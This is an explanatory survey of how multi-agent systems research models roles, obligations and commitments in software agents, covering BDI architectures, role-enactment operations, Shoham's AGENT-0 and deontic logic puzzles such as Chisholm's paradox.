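# Obligation, Commitment and Responsibility in Software Agents That Adopt Roles

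## What are agents, roles and mental states in this field?

A software agent is a program that perceives its surroundings and chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals. Agents often work in groups, called multi-agent systems, in which several programs, sometimes written independently, trade with each other, schedule aircraft or share out jobs. An agent in such a system usually has a role, such as bidding in an auction or reviewing papers for a conference. A role is a position that someone has defined separately from whoever fills it, with its own information, goals, duties and powers.

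An agent that takes on a role faces new demands, and others start to rely on it. One tradition in agent theory models those demands as part of the agent's internal state, stored alongside its beliefs and goals. Other researchers doubt that a duty or a promise is an internal state at all. The issue matters in practice because it bears on two linked questions: what changes inside an agent when it takes on a role, and what follows for those who rely on it?

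### Agents

People in the field have never agreed on one definition of "agent". Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, a survey that covers both theory and engineering, separated a weak notion that few contest from a stronger one that some do. On the weak notion an agent is a computer system with four properties:

- autonomy: it runs without direct intervention by people and has some control over its own actions and internal state;
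- social ability: it exchanges messages with other agents, and possibly with people;
- reactivity: it responds in good time to changes in its surroundings;
- pro-activeness: it also takes the initiative in pursuit of its goals.

The stronger notion adds that designers think of the system, or build it, in terms normally used for humans, such as belief, intention and obligation. In 1995, Wooldridge and Jennings sorted these terms into two families. Information attitudes (belief, knowledge) concern how the world is. Pro-attitudes (desire, intention, obligation, commitment, choice) guide what the agent does. Wooldridge and Jennings suggested that an agent needs at least one attitude from each family, but which combination suits an agent best was a matter of debate.

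In this literature, "mental state" means the stored beliefs, goals, intentions and similar items that a program uses to compute its decisions. The term does not imply that the program is conscious.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The best-known way to organise such a state is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, and an agent built on it is called a BDI agent. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true of its surroundings. Desires are the outcomes it would like to bring about, and they may conflict. Intentions are the goals or plans it has settled on.

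The argument that a rational agent needs intentions as well as beliefs and desires comes from philosophy. Bratman (1987) treated intentions as elements of partial plans, which organise a person's activity over time and make it possible to act in concert with others. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, used this account to outline the design of a machine. They start from the fact that thinking takes time, and that the world may change while the agent is still thinking. An agent that reconsidered every option at every moment would never keep up with the changes.

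Plans reduce how much an agent has to deliberate. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting has a specific problem to work on (how to get there), can ignore options that would make her miss it, and can arrange the rest of the day on the assumption that she will be there. Bratman and colleagues build the second of these effects into a filter, which screens out options that conflict with existing plans before the agent spends effort considering them. Plans can also be partial. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to pay cash for a book, but not necessarily with a plan to buy the book, since a credit card would do. Because no agent foresees everything, a second mechanism can override the filter and reopen a plan when something important enough comes up. It is hard to decide how sensitive this override should be, because an agent that reconsiders too readily loses the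 benefit of having plans, while one that reconsiders too rarely misses problems it should respond to.

In *BDI Agents* (1995), Rao and Georgeff argued for the same three components from an engineering problem, the sequencing of aircraft coming in to land. The system can't determine the wind everywhere from a single reading, so it has to store and update information, which makes up its beliefs. Its desires are its objectives, such as landing one flight at 19:00, landing another at 19:01 and getting the most out of the runway, which may not all be achievable together. If the system recalculates the best course of action whenever anything changes, it may spend its time calculating, but if it runs every chosen course to the end regardless, as ordinary programs do, it will sometimes continue with one that no longer makes sense. To avoid both problems, it stores its current choice, called its intention,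 and reconsiders it only occasionally.

Rao and Georgeff describe such an agent as running a short loop over an event queue and three data structures, one each for beliefs, desires and intentions. Each cycle goes as follows.

1. An option generator reads the event queue and returns a list of options, which are things the agent could now take on.
2. A deliberator selects some of them. This step is what "deliberation" refers to in the field.
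3. The interpreter, the program that runs the loop, adds the selected options to the intentions.
4. If some intention calls for a basic action at this moment, the agent performs it.
5. The interpreter puts on the queue any outside events that have occurred in the meantime.
6. It drops desires that the agent has fulfilled and intentions that it has carried out.
7. It drops desires that have become impossible and intentions that the agent can no longer realise, and the cycle starts again.

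OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data, ran up to seventy or eighty agents of this general kind at a time. One agent worked out the landing order and kept to it until it believed that all the aircraft had landed in that order, or until it no longer believed that the next aircraft could make its assigned time. A change in the wind was not by itself a reason to recalculate the order, although classical decision theory would have required it.

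Rao and Georgeff say that this loop is an idealisation, because the proofs it calls for are not computable in general, let alone fast enough for an airport. Their practical version stores only simple facts about the present. It keeps know-how in a library of ready-made plans, each with a triggering event, a condition that must hold before the agent can use the plan, and a body of actions and subgoals. An adopted plan becomes a stack of tasks, like the stack of pending calls in a running program. Several stacks can run side by side, and a stack can be suspended until some condition becomes true.

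Nothing in this model refers to other agents. Steps 6 and 7 drop an intention when the agent has succeeded or cannot succeed, but no step drops one because the task is no longer the agent's job. Rao and Georgeff knew that sociologists and researchers on distributed systems considered three attitudes too few, and they claimed only that the three are necessary. Six years later, Panzarasa, Jennings and Norman (2001) made the same complaint in *Social Mental Shaping*. They called existing BDI models solipsistic because everything in an agent's state came from its own drives, and they introduced roles to remedy this.

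### Roles and open systems

In a closed system, one team writes all the agents and can make them cooperative. Early work often assumed that agents have no conflicting goals and will always try to do what others ask. In an open system, such as an online marketplace that admits anyone's bidding program, agents built by strangers can enter and leave. The system's designer cannot read or rewrite their code and has no grounds to assume they will cooperate.

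The designer can write the roles. In *The ontological properties of social roles in multi-agent systems*, Boella and van der Torre (2007) describe social roles as a way for an institution to specify the activities it delegates while abstracting from the individuals who will carry them out. They note that researchers propose such social structures to control the autonomy of participants in open systems. An auction house can specify which moves the bidders and the auctioneer may make, and any program that makes the right moves can then take part. Separating roles from individuals also lets an institution fix an employee's wage before it has hired anyone, because the wage belongs to the post. An agent can hold several roles, and a role stays the same when an agent gives it up or hands it to a successor.

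A role includes duties, such as a conference programme chair's duty to select the papers, and may include permissions, such as permission to open certain files. Boella and van der Torre insist that roles also include power, which they think most models had missed. When the director of a department signs an order, the department owes the money. Permission to sign would not create that debt. The debt arises because the institution has a rule that counts the director's signature as the department's commitment, so the power exists only where the institution and its rules do. They add that institutions also depend on roles, since there is no school without a definition of "student". A role can therefore give an agent entering an open system abilities that no amount of its own programming could supply.

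The word "role" can be prescriptive or descriptive, and the two senses are easily confused. Panzarasa and colleagues distinguish them with the example of a secretary. The job description prescribes what any secretary should do, such as handling correspondence and taking minutes. A record of how a particular secretary spent a week is descriptive, and it might differ a good deal from the job description. One can judge the secretary by comparing the two. Some difference will remain even when everybody means well, because a role supplies only some of the attitudes that drive its holder, and the rest come from the individual. Two agents in the same role will therefore behave differently.

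In their model, Panzarasa and colleagues treat a role as a set of mental attitudes that an agent may adopt by occupying it. A secretary, for example, acquires the goal of furthering the boss's goals when required, even if the post of boss is vacant, because the goal comes with the position. A role might therefore change an agent's mental state before the agent has dealt with anyone.

### Obligation, commitment and responsibility

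Four notions recur wherever people discuss what a role brings with it, and ordinary speech runs them together.

An obligation is a requirement on a particular agent. It is often conditional, and often has a deadline and a sanction, the penalty for breaking it. For example, if you borrow a library book, you must return it by Friday or pay a fine. The library's general rule about returning books is a norm, a standard that holds for everyone in the group, and your obligation is that norm applied to your loan.

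Internal commitment is an agent's persistence with its own goal. A woman who decides to run every morning, tells nobody, and goes out even in the rain is committed in this sense. An intention contains such a commitment, which is why Panzarasa and colleagues, following the philosopher von Wright, speak of "self-commitment".

A social commitment is a relation between a debtor and a creditor. If you promise your neighbour that you will feed her cat while she is away, you are the debtor and she is the creditor. You remain committed even if you lose interest in feeding the cat. The psychologist Cristiano Castelfranchi argued in 1995 that such a relation does not reduce to the internal commitments of the parties. Whether it is a mental state at all remains in dispute.

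A person can be responsible for looking after something or for something that has happened. A babysitter has the first kind of responsibility when parents charge her with their child's safety for the evening. If the child gets hurt, they will ask whether she also has the second kind, which depends on whether the accident should be attributed to her. It may not be, even though the child was in her care.

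People often have obligations without matching intentions. A borrower who has forgotten about a library book is still obliged to return it. One natural view is that this obligation exists in the library's records and rules, and that nothing in the borrower's head corresponds to it. We can ask more precisely where a software agent's obligation is, provided it is clear what would count as finding it inside the agent.

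### Two readings of "internal state"

Wooldridge and Jennings wrote that an agent in the strong sense is either conceptualised in mental terms, which concerns how people think about it, or implemented in them, which is a quite different claim about how it is built.

On the first reading, to say that an agent has an intention or an obligation is to say that its memory contains a data structure which causes its behaviour, so that deleting the structure would change how the agent acts. Rao and Georgeff chose to build their architecture this way, though they grant that a designer can specify a system in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions without giving it a separate structure for each. They keep the structures because these help the system communicate with people and other agents, and because they expected them to make the system easier to build, maintain and verify. They report that in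 one air-combat simulator, replacing FORTRAN rules with explicit plans cut the time needed to change the pilots' tactics from two months to less than a day. This is encouraging evidence about maintenance, but it is the builders' own account of a single system, and it concerns plans, so it does not show that storing duties would bring a similar gain.

On the second reading, a mental state is something that an observer ascribes to a system because doing so predicts what the system will do. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Dennett (1981) distinguished three ways of predicting behaviour. From the physical stance, we use a thing's material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what it was built to do, as most of us do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation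 and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. People take this stance towards a chess computer when they reason that it will not take the knight because it can see that it would lose the rook. For Dennett, any system is a believer in the full sense if this method yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour.

Mental states can be ascribed to anything, but doing so isn't always useful. The computer scientist Yoav Shoham gives the example of a light switch described as a cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to. He says the description is coherent but unhelpful, since we already have a simpler mechanical one. Dennett rules out a lectern that "wants" to stay where it is on similar grounds, because we knew it would stay put before we ascribed any desires to it. He also denies that ascription is merely subjective, because although observers can choose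 whether to adopt the stance, how well it then predicts is a matter of fact.

The two readings are logically independent. Dennett thought it beyond serious doubt that people's behaviour shows a pattern we can describe in terms of belief and desire. The claim that a matching pattern exists in the machinery of the brain is a further, empirical one. He thought some version of it would probably turn out true, but that those who found it obvious were confusing it with the first claim.

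For software, the two readings differ in what counts as evidence. Suppose a buyer's agent in a marketplace always pays within the agreed three days. On the second reading, this record is good evidence that the agent has the obligation, in the only sense that matters for prediction, and a seller who cannot see the code has little other evidence. On the first reading, the record doesn't show whether the agent has the obligation. The agent may contain a stored duty to pay, or it may just clear its accounts every night for reasons unconnected with what it owes. These two kinds of agent would behave differently if circumstances changed, for example if the nightly job stopped running. Access to the code would help to tell them apart, but the labels in it are not enough. On Dennett's account, only the part an internal feature plays in regulating behaviour can make it a representation. If a programmer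 names a variable "obligation" but no later step of the program consults it, the variable does not represent an obligation.

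## What changes inside an agent when it adopts a role?

A program that adopts a role has to acquire goals or rules that it uses in later decisions. Dastani, Dignum and Dignum (2003), in *Role-Assignment in Open Agent Societies*, had in mind programs such as a personal shopping assistant, which might be a buyer in an online auction for an afternoon and then go back to other work. Because such agents take up roles only temporarily, Dastani et al. saw a need to define precisely what taking up a role means and how an agent must change when it enters an open system.

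A group that included some of the same researchers later split role-taking into four operations. They defined each one formally so that programmers could build it into agent languages such as 3APL, in which an agent consists of beliefs, goals, plans and rules for acting on them.

### A role as information, objectives and rules

In the four-operation model, a role r is a triple:

r = ⟨I, O, R⟩

I is the information that comes with the role, O is its set of objectives, and R is the set of rules the holder follows to pursue the objectives and respond to events. For a buyer at an auction, the smallest permitted raise might be part of I, the objective of winning the lot part of O, and a rule to bid again when outbid part of R.

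The agent has a single store of beliefs, B. It keeps goals, plans and rules in separate bundles: one bundle of its own, one for the role it is currently playing, and one for each role that it has adopted but is not playing at the moment. Its whole state is therefore:

⟨B, own bundle, active role, suspended roles⟩

The four operations change this state as follows.

- **Adopting** a role (the technical term is "enacting") adds I to the agent's beliefs and stores O and R as a new bundle.
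- **Activating** a role makes its bundle the active one, and the agent starts to reason with it.
- **Suspending** a role ("deactivating") takes the bundle out of use but keeps it in storage.
- **Leaving** a role ("deacting") deletes the bundle, including any plans the agent has made for the role.

Only one role can be active at a time, so an agent that is both a buyer and a seller has to suspend one role to act in the other. The designer therefore doesn't have to specify what happens when the rules of two roles apply to the same event. But the model represents some real positions poorly. For example, a real buyer's three-day payment deadline keeps running while the buyer acts as a seller.

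Two conditions, coherence and consistency, need checking before an agent adopts a role. A role is coherent if its objectives don't exclude one another and its information doesn't already rule them out. Consistency concerns the fit between the role and the agent. At a minimum, the agent's beliefs (B) and the role's information (I) must not together imply a contradiction, or the agent will end up believing, for example, both that an auction closes at noon and that it doesn't. A clash between the agent's own goals and the role's objectives is less damaging because the two are kept in separate sets. A cautious designer might still refuse adoption in that case, while a more permissive one would let the agent hold both and choose between them when it acts.

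### An auction, step by step

Suppose a shopping agent has the goal of getting a camera for its owner, a budget of 100 euros, and its own rule to look for a cheaper item if something costs more than the budget. An auction house defines two roles.

- Buyer. Information: each raise must be at least 5 euros. Objective: win the lot. Rules: when outbid, bid again; after winning, pay within three days.
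- Seller. Information: the house keeps 10 per cent of the price. Objective: sell the lot. Rule: once the buyer has paid, ship the goods.

The agent bids for a camera, breaks off to sell an old lens, and then gives up both roles.

| Step | Beliefs | Own bundle | Active role | Suspended roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | budget is 100 | get a camera; look for cheaper | none | none |
| Adopt buyer | budget is 100; raises are at least 5 | unchanged | none | buyer |
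| Activate buyer | unchanged | unchanged | buyer | none |
| Bid 80, lose the lead to a bid of 85 | as before, plus: a rival bid 85 | unchanged | buyer, with a plan to bid 90 | none |
| Suspend buyer | unchanged | unchanged | none | buyer, with a plan to bid 90 |
| Adopt seller | as before, plus: the fee is 10 per cent | unchanged | none | buyer, with a plan to bid 90; seller |
| Activate seller | unchanged | unchanged | seller | buyer, with a plan to bid 90 |
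| Suspend seller, then leave both roles | budget is 100; raises are at least 5; a rival bid 85; the fee is 10 per cent | get a camera; look for cheaper | none | none |

After the second step, the agent is a buyer, but it does not bid, so an observer could detect the change only by reading its memory.

In the last row, the agent's own goals and rules are the same as in the first, but it has three beliefs that it lacked at the start. Adopting a role and then leaving it restores the original agent only if the agent already believed everything in I and learned nothing while it held the role. In general, it ends up with at least the beliefs in B ∪ I.

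It is often useful for an agent to keep the beliefs it gained in a role after leaving it. A rival's bid, for example, is a fact about the price of cameras, and the agent can use it when it looks for a cheaper one. But these beliefs can also change how the agent behaves in its own affairs, sometimes harmfully. Someone who has chaired a conference still knows who reviewed which paper after stepping down. Beliefs can also go out of date, for instance if the auction house raises the minimum bid after the agent has left and nobody tells it. To undo the change completely, the agent would have to record where each belief came from and trace every conclusion it had drawn from the beliefs it was about to delete.

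### Whose rules come first

While a role is active, the agent has two sets of rules that may apply to the same event. Suppose the rival had bid 98 euros, making 103 the next permitted bid. The buyer role has a rule to bid again, while the agent's own rule is to look for something cheaper.

One solution is to fix the order in which the agent tries its rules. With a "social" order, it tries the role's rules first and its own only if none of those apply. With a "selfish" order, it does the reverse. Given the same rules, the social agent bids 103 euros and may spend money it doesn't have, while the selfish agent drops out of the bidding. An auction house in an open system cannot rely on an agent to use either order, because the order is part of the agent's own program.

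A fixed order is also crude because it ranks all of the role's rules above all of the agent's own, or the reverse, regardless of how much is at stake on each side. Other procedures resolve each conflict according to the particular case.

This state omits some things that matter about a role. It includes the buyer's rule to pay within three days, but no entry records that the seller is entitled to the money. The triple also has no separate place for the powers that Boella and van der Torre consider essential to a role. The operations specify what leaving does to an agent, but not whether the agent is permitted to leave.

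### Social mental shaping

Panzarasa and colleagues approached the same change with a logic for describing agents rather than a set of instructions for programming them. They use the term "social mental shaping" for any influence that roles or other agents have on an agent's mental state. Cavedon and Sonenberg's earlier framework, from 1998, attached goals to roles and assumed that an agent taking on a role would adopt all of them. Panzarasa and colleagues thought this assumption too strong, because an autonomous agent may have its own reasons for declining some of a role's goals.

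In their model, a role has beliefs, goals and intentions but no desires, because they take desires to reflect the freedom of an agent that can think. A role cannot think, so only an agent that holds the role can, for example, turn one of the role's goals into an intention.

A role's intentions are mandatory and include regulations, job descriptions and orders from superiors, while its goals are optional. For example, a secretary is expected but not obliged to be friendly to people in the department. Panzarasa and colleagues defend this distinction on practical grounds. Goals are only loosely tied to behaviour and nobody can observe them directly, so an agent could easily evade a rule that required it to adopt one. However, they don't apply the distinction consistently. When they introduce it, they say a secretary may be obliged to adopt the *goal* of supervising the boss's correspondence.

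They then define influence. A role r influences an agent a to hold an attitude (a belief, goal or intention) towards p when four conditions are met:

1. the attitude towards p belongs to r;
2. a believes that it does;
3. a occupies r;
4. if a occupies r, then a has the attitude towards p.

No other agent appears in these conditions, which is the formal basis for their claim that the secretary's role shapes her even while the post of boss is vacant. This also distinguishes a role from a social relationship, which in their logic requires two agents in related roles, each aware of the connection, aware that the other is aware of it, and so on.

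The fourth condition is meant to express the influence itself, but given that a occupies r, it adds only that a has the attitude. This is because "if... then" in this logic is the material conditional, which is true whenever its second part is true. A secretary who has always intended to keep correspondence in order, and would do so without the job, therefore meets all four conditions. Panzarasa and colleagues accept such cases because the role gives her a further reason to keep her intention. This is a fair description of a person, but the formula doesn't represent reasons, so it can't distinguish a role that changed its holder's attitude from one that matched an attitude she already had.

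For mandatory intentions they add a stronger principle: an agent that occupies a role, and believes that a mandatory intention belongs to that role, automatically adopts the intention. If nobody has told the secretary about some part of her job, the principle gives her no intention to do it, although her employer may well think she is still required to.

Both the role and actual colleagues then influence the agent. Panzarasa et al. name four kinds of influence from colleagues, according to what the agent takes over: desires (imitation), goals (adoption), intentions (adhesion) and beliefs (exploitation). Exploitation in this sense needn't be unfair to the colleague. For example, Fred, who does the lifting in a two-person delivery team, believes there is a schedule for the day because Ann, the driver, has it. He hasn't read it and doesn't need to, since he can ask her.

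### When a role contradicts itself or its holder

Panzarasa and colleagues allow a role to contain contradictory information and more expectations than anyone could meet. Their example is a managing director whose finance director cares mainly about cash flow while the marketing director wants products that satisfy customers. Such roles are common in real organisations, so a model that excluded them would leave out a good deal.

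They do require the agent to be consistent. A set of axioms excludes contradictions between attitudes that come from different social sources, labelled S1 and S2. For goals the axiom is:

Goal_S1(a, p) → ¬Goal_S2(a, ¬p)

One axiom requires that if one social source has given an agent the goal that p, no other source has given it the goal that not-p. Similar axioms cover beliefs and intentions, and others relate socially motivated attitudes to those the agent has formed for itself. Goals and intentions also must not contradict beliefs. Desires are exempt, because someone can want to be healthy and also want to smoke.

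Suppose a manager would like to run her team in a relaxed way, but her position calls for a formal and directive style. The axioms imply that she cannot have both goals, but they don't determine which she gives up. Panzarasa and colleagues hold that an agent must keep a mandatory attitude and drop or change whatever conflicts with it. If no mandatory attitude is involved, the agent chooses by ranking its preferences or how influential each role is. They leave the details of both rankings to later work.

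The principle of automatic adoption causes a problem when a role's mandatory attitudes conflict. Suppose a role includes a mandatory intention that p and another that not-p, which the model permits. An agent that occupies the role and knows about both intentions must automatically adopt both, but the axioms forbid it to intend both p and not-p. So no agent can occupy such a role while fully understanding it. The same argument applies to an agent with two roles whose mandatory intentions clash. In their prose, Panzarasa and colleagues expect such an agent to neglect or modify some of what its role demands, as people surely do. The principle of automatic adoption does not allow this, so the axioms describe only agents whose conflicts are already resolved.

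An agent with separate bundles can hold conflicting goals. It can store the goal of spending no more than 100 euros in its own bundle and the goal of winning the lot in the buyer's bundle, and it need not choose between them until it has to act. The drawback is that its goals may not make sense together, and a crude ordering of rules may then decide what it does.

Separate bundles also make it easier to leave a role. If a secretary already intended to keep the correspondence in order before she took the job, that intention appears in both her own bundle and the role's. Deleting the role's copy leaves hers intact. Panzarasa and colleagues distinguish individually motivated attitudes from socially motivated ones, which would be a start on the same problem, but they have no operation for leaving a role. They leave for future research the case of an agent that joins a system, takes on some attitudes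 and later gives them up, along with the larger questions of why and when social influence occurs.

### An experiment with the sale of a company

Panzarasa and colleagues tried out their framework on the sale of a privately held company. The seller wants to raise as much money as possible from its shares. It can sell to small investors, who have almost no way to monitor the firm, or look for an active investor, who would buy a controlling block and contribute expertise. The researchers programmed agents for the seller and the investors in UM-PRS, a BDI system with ready-made plans, and wrote a separate plan for each of the seller's strategies.

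- In *Sequential 1* the seller negotiates with the active investor first. It then offers the remaining shares to the small investors and tells them whether the controlling block has gone.
- In *Sequential 2* the order is reversed, and the active investor learns whether the small investors have bought.
- *Sequential 2 with influence* keeps that order, but the seller also gives the active investor more detailed information to justify the price, such as the price already agreed with others.
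- In *Parallel* the seller negotiates with both sides at once, and lets each know about the other negotiation.
- In *Public offering* it sells everything to small investors at a single price, without further information.

In terms of social mental shaping, the active investor may adopt the seller's goal that the controlling block be sold. Either side may also adopt some of the other's beliefs, for example about what the shares are worth or what expertise the investor would bring.

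The team ran these strategies on simulated data and measured revenue while varying the seller's flexibility, or how far it would move from its ideal price. When the seller was inflexible, both plain sequential strategies did badly. Panzarasa and colleagues suggest that the seller learned from the first negotiation what its shares might fetch, expected more from the second, and failed to reach a deal because it was unwilling to concede. With the added influence, the seller could be less flexible and still raise more money. At medium and high flexibility, the public offering raised the least.

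The designers call these experiments preliminary, and they are weak evidence about roles. The results appear in a single graph, without the number of runs or any measure of how much they varied. The experiments compare selling strategies but have no control condition in which the agents lack role-based attitudes, so they cannot show whether those attitudes improved anything. The success of the influence strategy is also hard to interpret. The designers expected a better-informed investor to be more willing to accept an offer, but they do not explain how the investor's program turned information into willingness. If they built that response in, the higher revenue largely follows from their assumption. The experiments do show that programmers can describe a negotiation in these terms and then run it.

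### Can this agent fill this role?

An agent can be unable to perform a role even when its beliefs and goals are fully consistent with those of the role. For example, a robot without a colour sensor cannot fill a role that requires it to find coloured blocks. Dastani and colleagues had asked under what conditions an agent can enact a role, and van Riemsdijk, Dignum and colleagues (2011) addressed the question of ability in *Reflection about Capabilities for Role Enactment*. They wanted agents to examine their own capabilities before accepting a role.

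Van Riemsdijk and colleagues use Blocks World for Teams as their test case, a simulated building with nine rooms. Robots have to find coloured blocks in the rooms and bring them to a drop zone in a given colour order. A robot sees the blocks in a room only after entering it, only one robot can be in a room at a time, and robots cannot see each other. The researchers define two roles for outside agents. Searchers check the rooms and pass on where the blocks are, and Deliverers fetch the right ones. Each role depends on the other. Norms also require a Deliverer to tell the others which blocks it has put down, and forbid two Searchers from being in the same room at once.

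A third role, the Gatekeeper, controls admission by asking applicants about their capabilities and assigning roles based on their answers. The organisation's designer writes the Gatekeeper, although outsiders may write the programs that search and deliver. An agent applies because it believes the role will serve some of its own goals. Once accepted, it commits itself to the role's objectives.

To answer the Gatekeeper, an agent needs beliefs about which actions it can carry out, what it can perceive and communicate, and which goals it can achieve. A Searcher, for example, has to be able to go to a room, recognise colours, report what it finds and get all the rooms checked. *Programming Role Enactment through Reflection* (2011), by the same team, covers the process of role enactment, including the exchange between applicant and Gatekeeper.

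Self-examination has a weakness in an open system because the Gatekeeper relies on what the applicant tells it, and the applicant may be lying or wrong about itself. Even an honest agent can be wrong, since it may go on believing that it can recognise colours after its sensor breaks.

It is also unclear what it means for an agent to be able to do something. A Searcher with working wheels cannot enter a room that another robot occupies. If we say that it has the capability but lacks the opportunity, then having the capability does not guarantee that the room gets checked. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues left it to future work to define when an agent has a capability and how it can find out that it does. They also proposed that norms could express which capabilities a role requires. If such a norm applies for as long as an agent holds the role, a Searcher whose colour sensor fails halfway through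 the job breaches the norm despite having done nothing wrong.

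## How can an obligation be part of an agent's mental state?

The most direct way to put an obligation inside an agent is to store it in memory beside the agent's beliefs. Shoham (1993), in *Agent-oriented programming*, proposed a style of programming based on this idea, in which each module's state consists of beliefs, capabilities and obligations. Modules send each other messages of fixed kinds, such as requests and offers.

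Shoham thought a programmer could justifiably call part of a machine an obligation only if three conditions were met. There had to be a precise theory of obligation that roughly matched the ordinary use of the word, the part had to behave as the theory required, and the theory had to help in designing or analysing the machine.

### Shoham's operators

His theory has three basic operators, each with a time attached, and a fourth that he defines from one of them. Written on one line, they are:

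- B(a, t, φ): at time t, agent a believes φ.
- OBL(a, b, t, φ): at time t, agent a is obliged to agent b to make φ true.
- CAN(a, t, φ): at time t, agent a is capable of making φ true.
- DEC(a, t, φ) = OBL(a, a, t, φ): at time t, agent a has decided on φ.

The statement φ has its own time, so a robot can be obliged at noon to have a door open at three.

The last line defines a decision as an obligation to oneself. Shoham uses "obligation" and "commitment" interchangeably, so OBL covers both an agent's obligations to others and its persistence with its own choices. The definition also explains why an agent can change its mind about its decisions but can't cancel its obligations to others, since an agent can cancel only the obligations owed to it.

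OBL says nothing about what the agent wants. Shoham left desires and goals out of his basic theory, and required only that an agent's state satisfy some constraints:

- Consistency: an agent's obligations at any one time, to all its creditors together, do not contradict each other.
- Good faith: if an agent is obliged to make φ true, it believes that it is able to and that φ will come true.
- Introspection: if an agent has an obligation, it believes that it has it, and if it lacks one, it believes that it lacks it.

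Obligations also persist by default. They end if the creditor releases the agent, or if the agent realises that it can no longer do what it owes.

### One rule, from request to action

AGENT-0 is a small programming language that Shoham built on this theory. A program lists the agent's capabilities, its initial beliefs and its commitment rules. Each rule has a condition on incoming messages, a condition on the agent's mental state, and one or more actions, each paired with the agent it will be owed to. At regular intervals, the interpreter reads new messages, updates the beliefs and commitments, then carries out any commitments that are due.

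Shoham's example is an airline's booking agent. One of its rules applies when a customer requests a boarding pass, the agent believes that the flight has seats left, and the agent is not already committed to issuing the same passenger a pass for any flight at that time. A request from a passenger called Smith goes through the following steps.

1. On 1 March, Smith requests a pass for flight 293, which leaves San Francisco for New York at 10:00 on 18 April.
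2. The interpreter matches the request to the rule and fills in the passenger, flight and time.
3. It checks the rule's mental condition against the agent's stored beliefs and commitments.
4. It checks that the agent is capable of the actions and has no commitment to refrain from them.
5. It stores two commitments. The agent owes itself a reduction of the seat count by one, which makes this a decision, and it owes Smith a boarding pass.
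6. The interpreter carries out the first commitment almost at once, and the agent now believes that the flight has one seat fewer.
7. Smith asks whether the airline is committed to issuing the pass, and the agent confirms that it is. This simple program would not have told him otherwise.
8. At 9:00 on 18 April, Smith reports that he is at the airport. The commitment was to issue the pass an hour before departure if he was present, so the interpreter checks this belief and issues the pass.

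This obligation is internal in the stronger of the two senses of "internal state" because the stored entry causes the behaviour. If someone deleted the entry on 17 April, Smith would get no pass.

### What AGENT-0 cannot express

An AGENT-0 agent can commit itself only to actions that it can execute directly. It can have an obligation to Smith to issue him a boarding pass, but not to get him to New York, which would take planning. Its successor, PLACA, added planning. *Modeling and Programming with Commitment Rules in Agent Factory* (Collier and O'Hare, 2009) describes PLACA as modelling the agent's intentions instead of its commitments. AGENT-0 also has no roles, though Shoham listed social roles and rules among the extensions that a society of agents would need. Wooldridge and Jennings pointed out that Shoham had given no formal semantics for the logic.

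The language has no construct for a breach. Suppose the programmer had made the capability to issue passes depend on a working printer, and the printer breaks on 17 April. As soon as the agent learns of this, the interpreter deletes its commitment to Smith. Shoham recommends that programmers write a rule that makes the agent inform the creditor, but AGENT-0 doesn't enforce this. After the deletion, the commitment database has no record that Smith was owed a pass, so it provides no basis for a penalty or an apology.

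The theory's good-faith constraint, which says that an agent with an obligation believes it will fulfil it, creates a similar difficulty. If the agent's beliefs are consistent, an agent that believes it will not fulfil an obligation doesn't have that obligation. A debtor who has firmly decided not to pay would therefore owe nothing. The logic allows an agent to fail unexpectedly, because its belief that φ will come true may be false, but it doesn't allow an agent to break an obligation knowingly.

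Consistency across all creditors is also a strong requirement. People do promise incompatible things to different people, and we usually think they have broken one of the promises, not that they never made it.

### A logic in which duties can be broken

Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum, in *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, treat norms as constraints that are ideal but can be violated. If a library specified "every book comes back on time" as a hard constraint on its system, it could not describe a late book or the fine for one. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, is a natural tool for specifying such norms. McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, trace it as an academic discipline to a 1951 paper by von Wright.

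In the standard system, Oφ means that φ ought to be the case. The formula is true if φ holds in every ideal situation, that is, every situation in which all duties are fulfilled. The main axiom, called D, excludes conflicting duties:

Oφ → ¬O¬φ

A second axiom, called K, lets obligations combine:

O(φ → ψ) → (Oφ → Oψ)

The system does not include Oφ → φ, so something can be obligatory and still not happen. The system can therefore describe a breach, but it has trouble with duties that arise from one.

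Suppose a conference reviewer ought to deliver a review (r). If she delivers it, she ought not to call for a replacement (c), since that would waste another reviewer's time. If she doesn't deliver it, she ought to call for one. She doesn't deliver it. This situation is ordinary, but a natural translation of it into logic leads to a contradiction.

1. O r (premise)
2. O(r → ¬c) (premise)
3. ¬r → O c (premise)
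4. ¬r (premise)
5. O ¬c (from 1 and 2, by K)
6. O c (from 3 and 4)
7. ¬O ¬c (from 6, by D), which contradicts line 5

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a version of this puzzle in 1963. Rewriting the third premise as O(¬r → c) removes the contradiction but makes the premise redundant. It already follows from O r, because r makes "if not r, then c" true whatever c is. O(¬r → ¬c) follows for the same reason, so the reviewer who has failed to deliver learns nothing about what to do next.

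Shoham's constraints avoid this contradiction in an unsatisfactory way. Once the reviewer believes that she won't deliver, the good faith constraint implies that she is no longer obliged to deliver, so the first premise is false. She can then be obliged to call for a replacement, but the theory no longer represents that call as making up for something she failed to do.

The usual fix is to make the condition part of the obligation. O(φ | ψ) means that φ ought to be the case given ψ, and it is true if φ holds in the best of the situations in which ψ holds. This requires ranking situations instead of only dividing them into ideal and not ideal. It is best for the reviewer to deliver and make no call, but if she doesn't deliver, calling is better than staying silent. O(¬c | r) and O(c | ¬r) are then both true, and they don't conflict because they apply to different sets of situations.

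An agent still has to work out which conditional obligations apply to it now. If it drops the condition from O(c | ¬r) as soon as ¬r is true, it gets O c, and the earlier contradiction can return. One policy is to take as given only what the agent can no longer change. Until the deadline, the reviewer ought to deliver and not call. After the deadline, she ought to call if she has not delivered. But this policy works badly when a reviewer could still deliver and has decided not to. Under it, she ought not to call for a replacement, although the programme chair would much rather hear from her.

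### From role to commitment to obligation

The standard operator O doesn't specify who has the duty or to whom it is owed. Fasli (2002), in *On Commitments, Roles, and Obligations*, addressed this for BDI agents by separating general obligations from obligations that a bearer owes to a single counterparty. She also connected the second kind to roles, each of which carries one or more social commitments that give rise to obligations.

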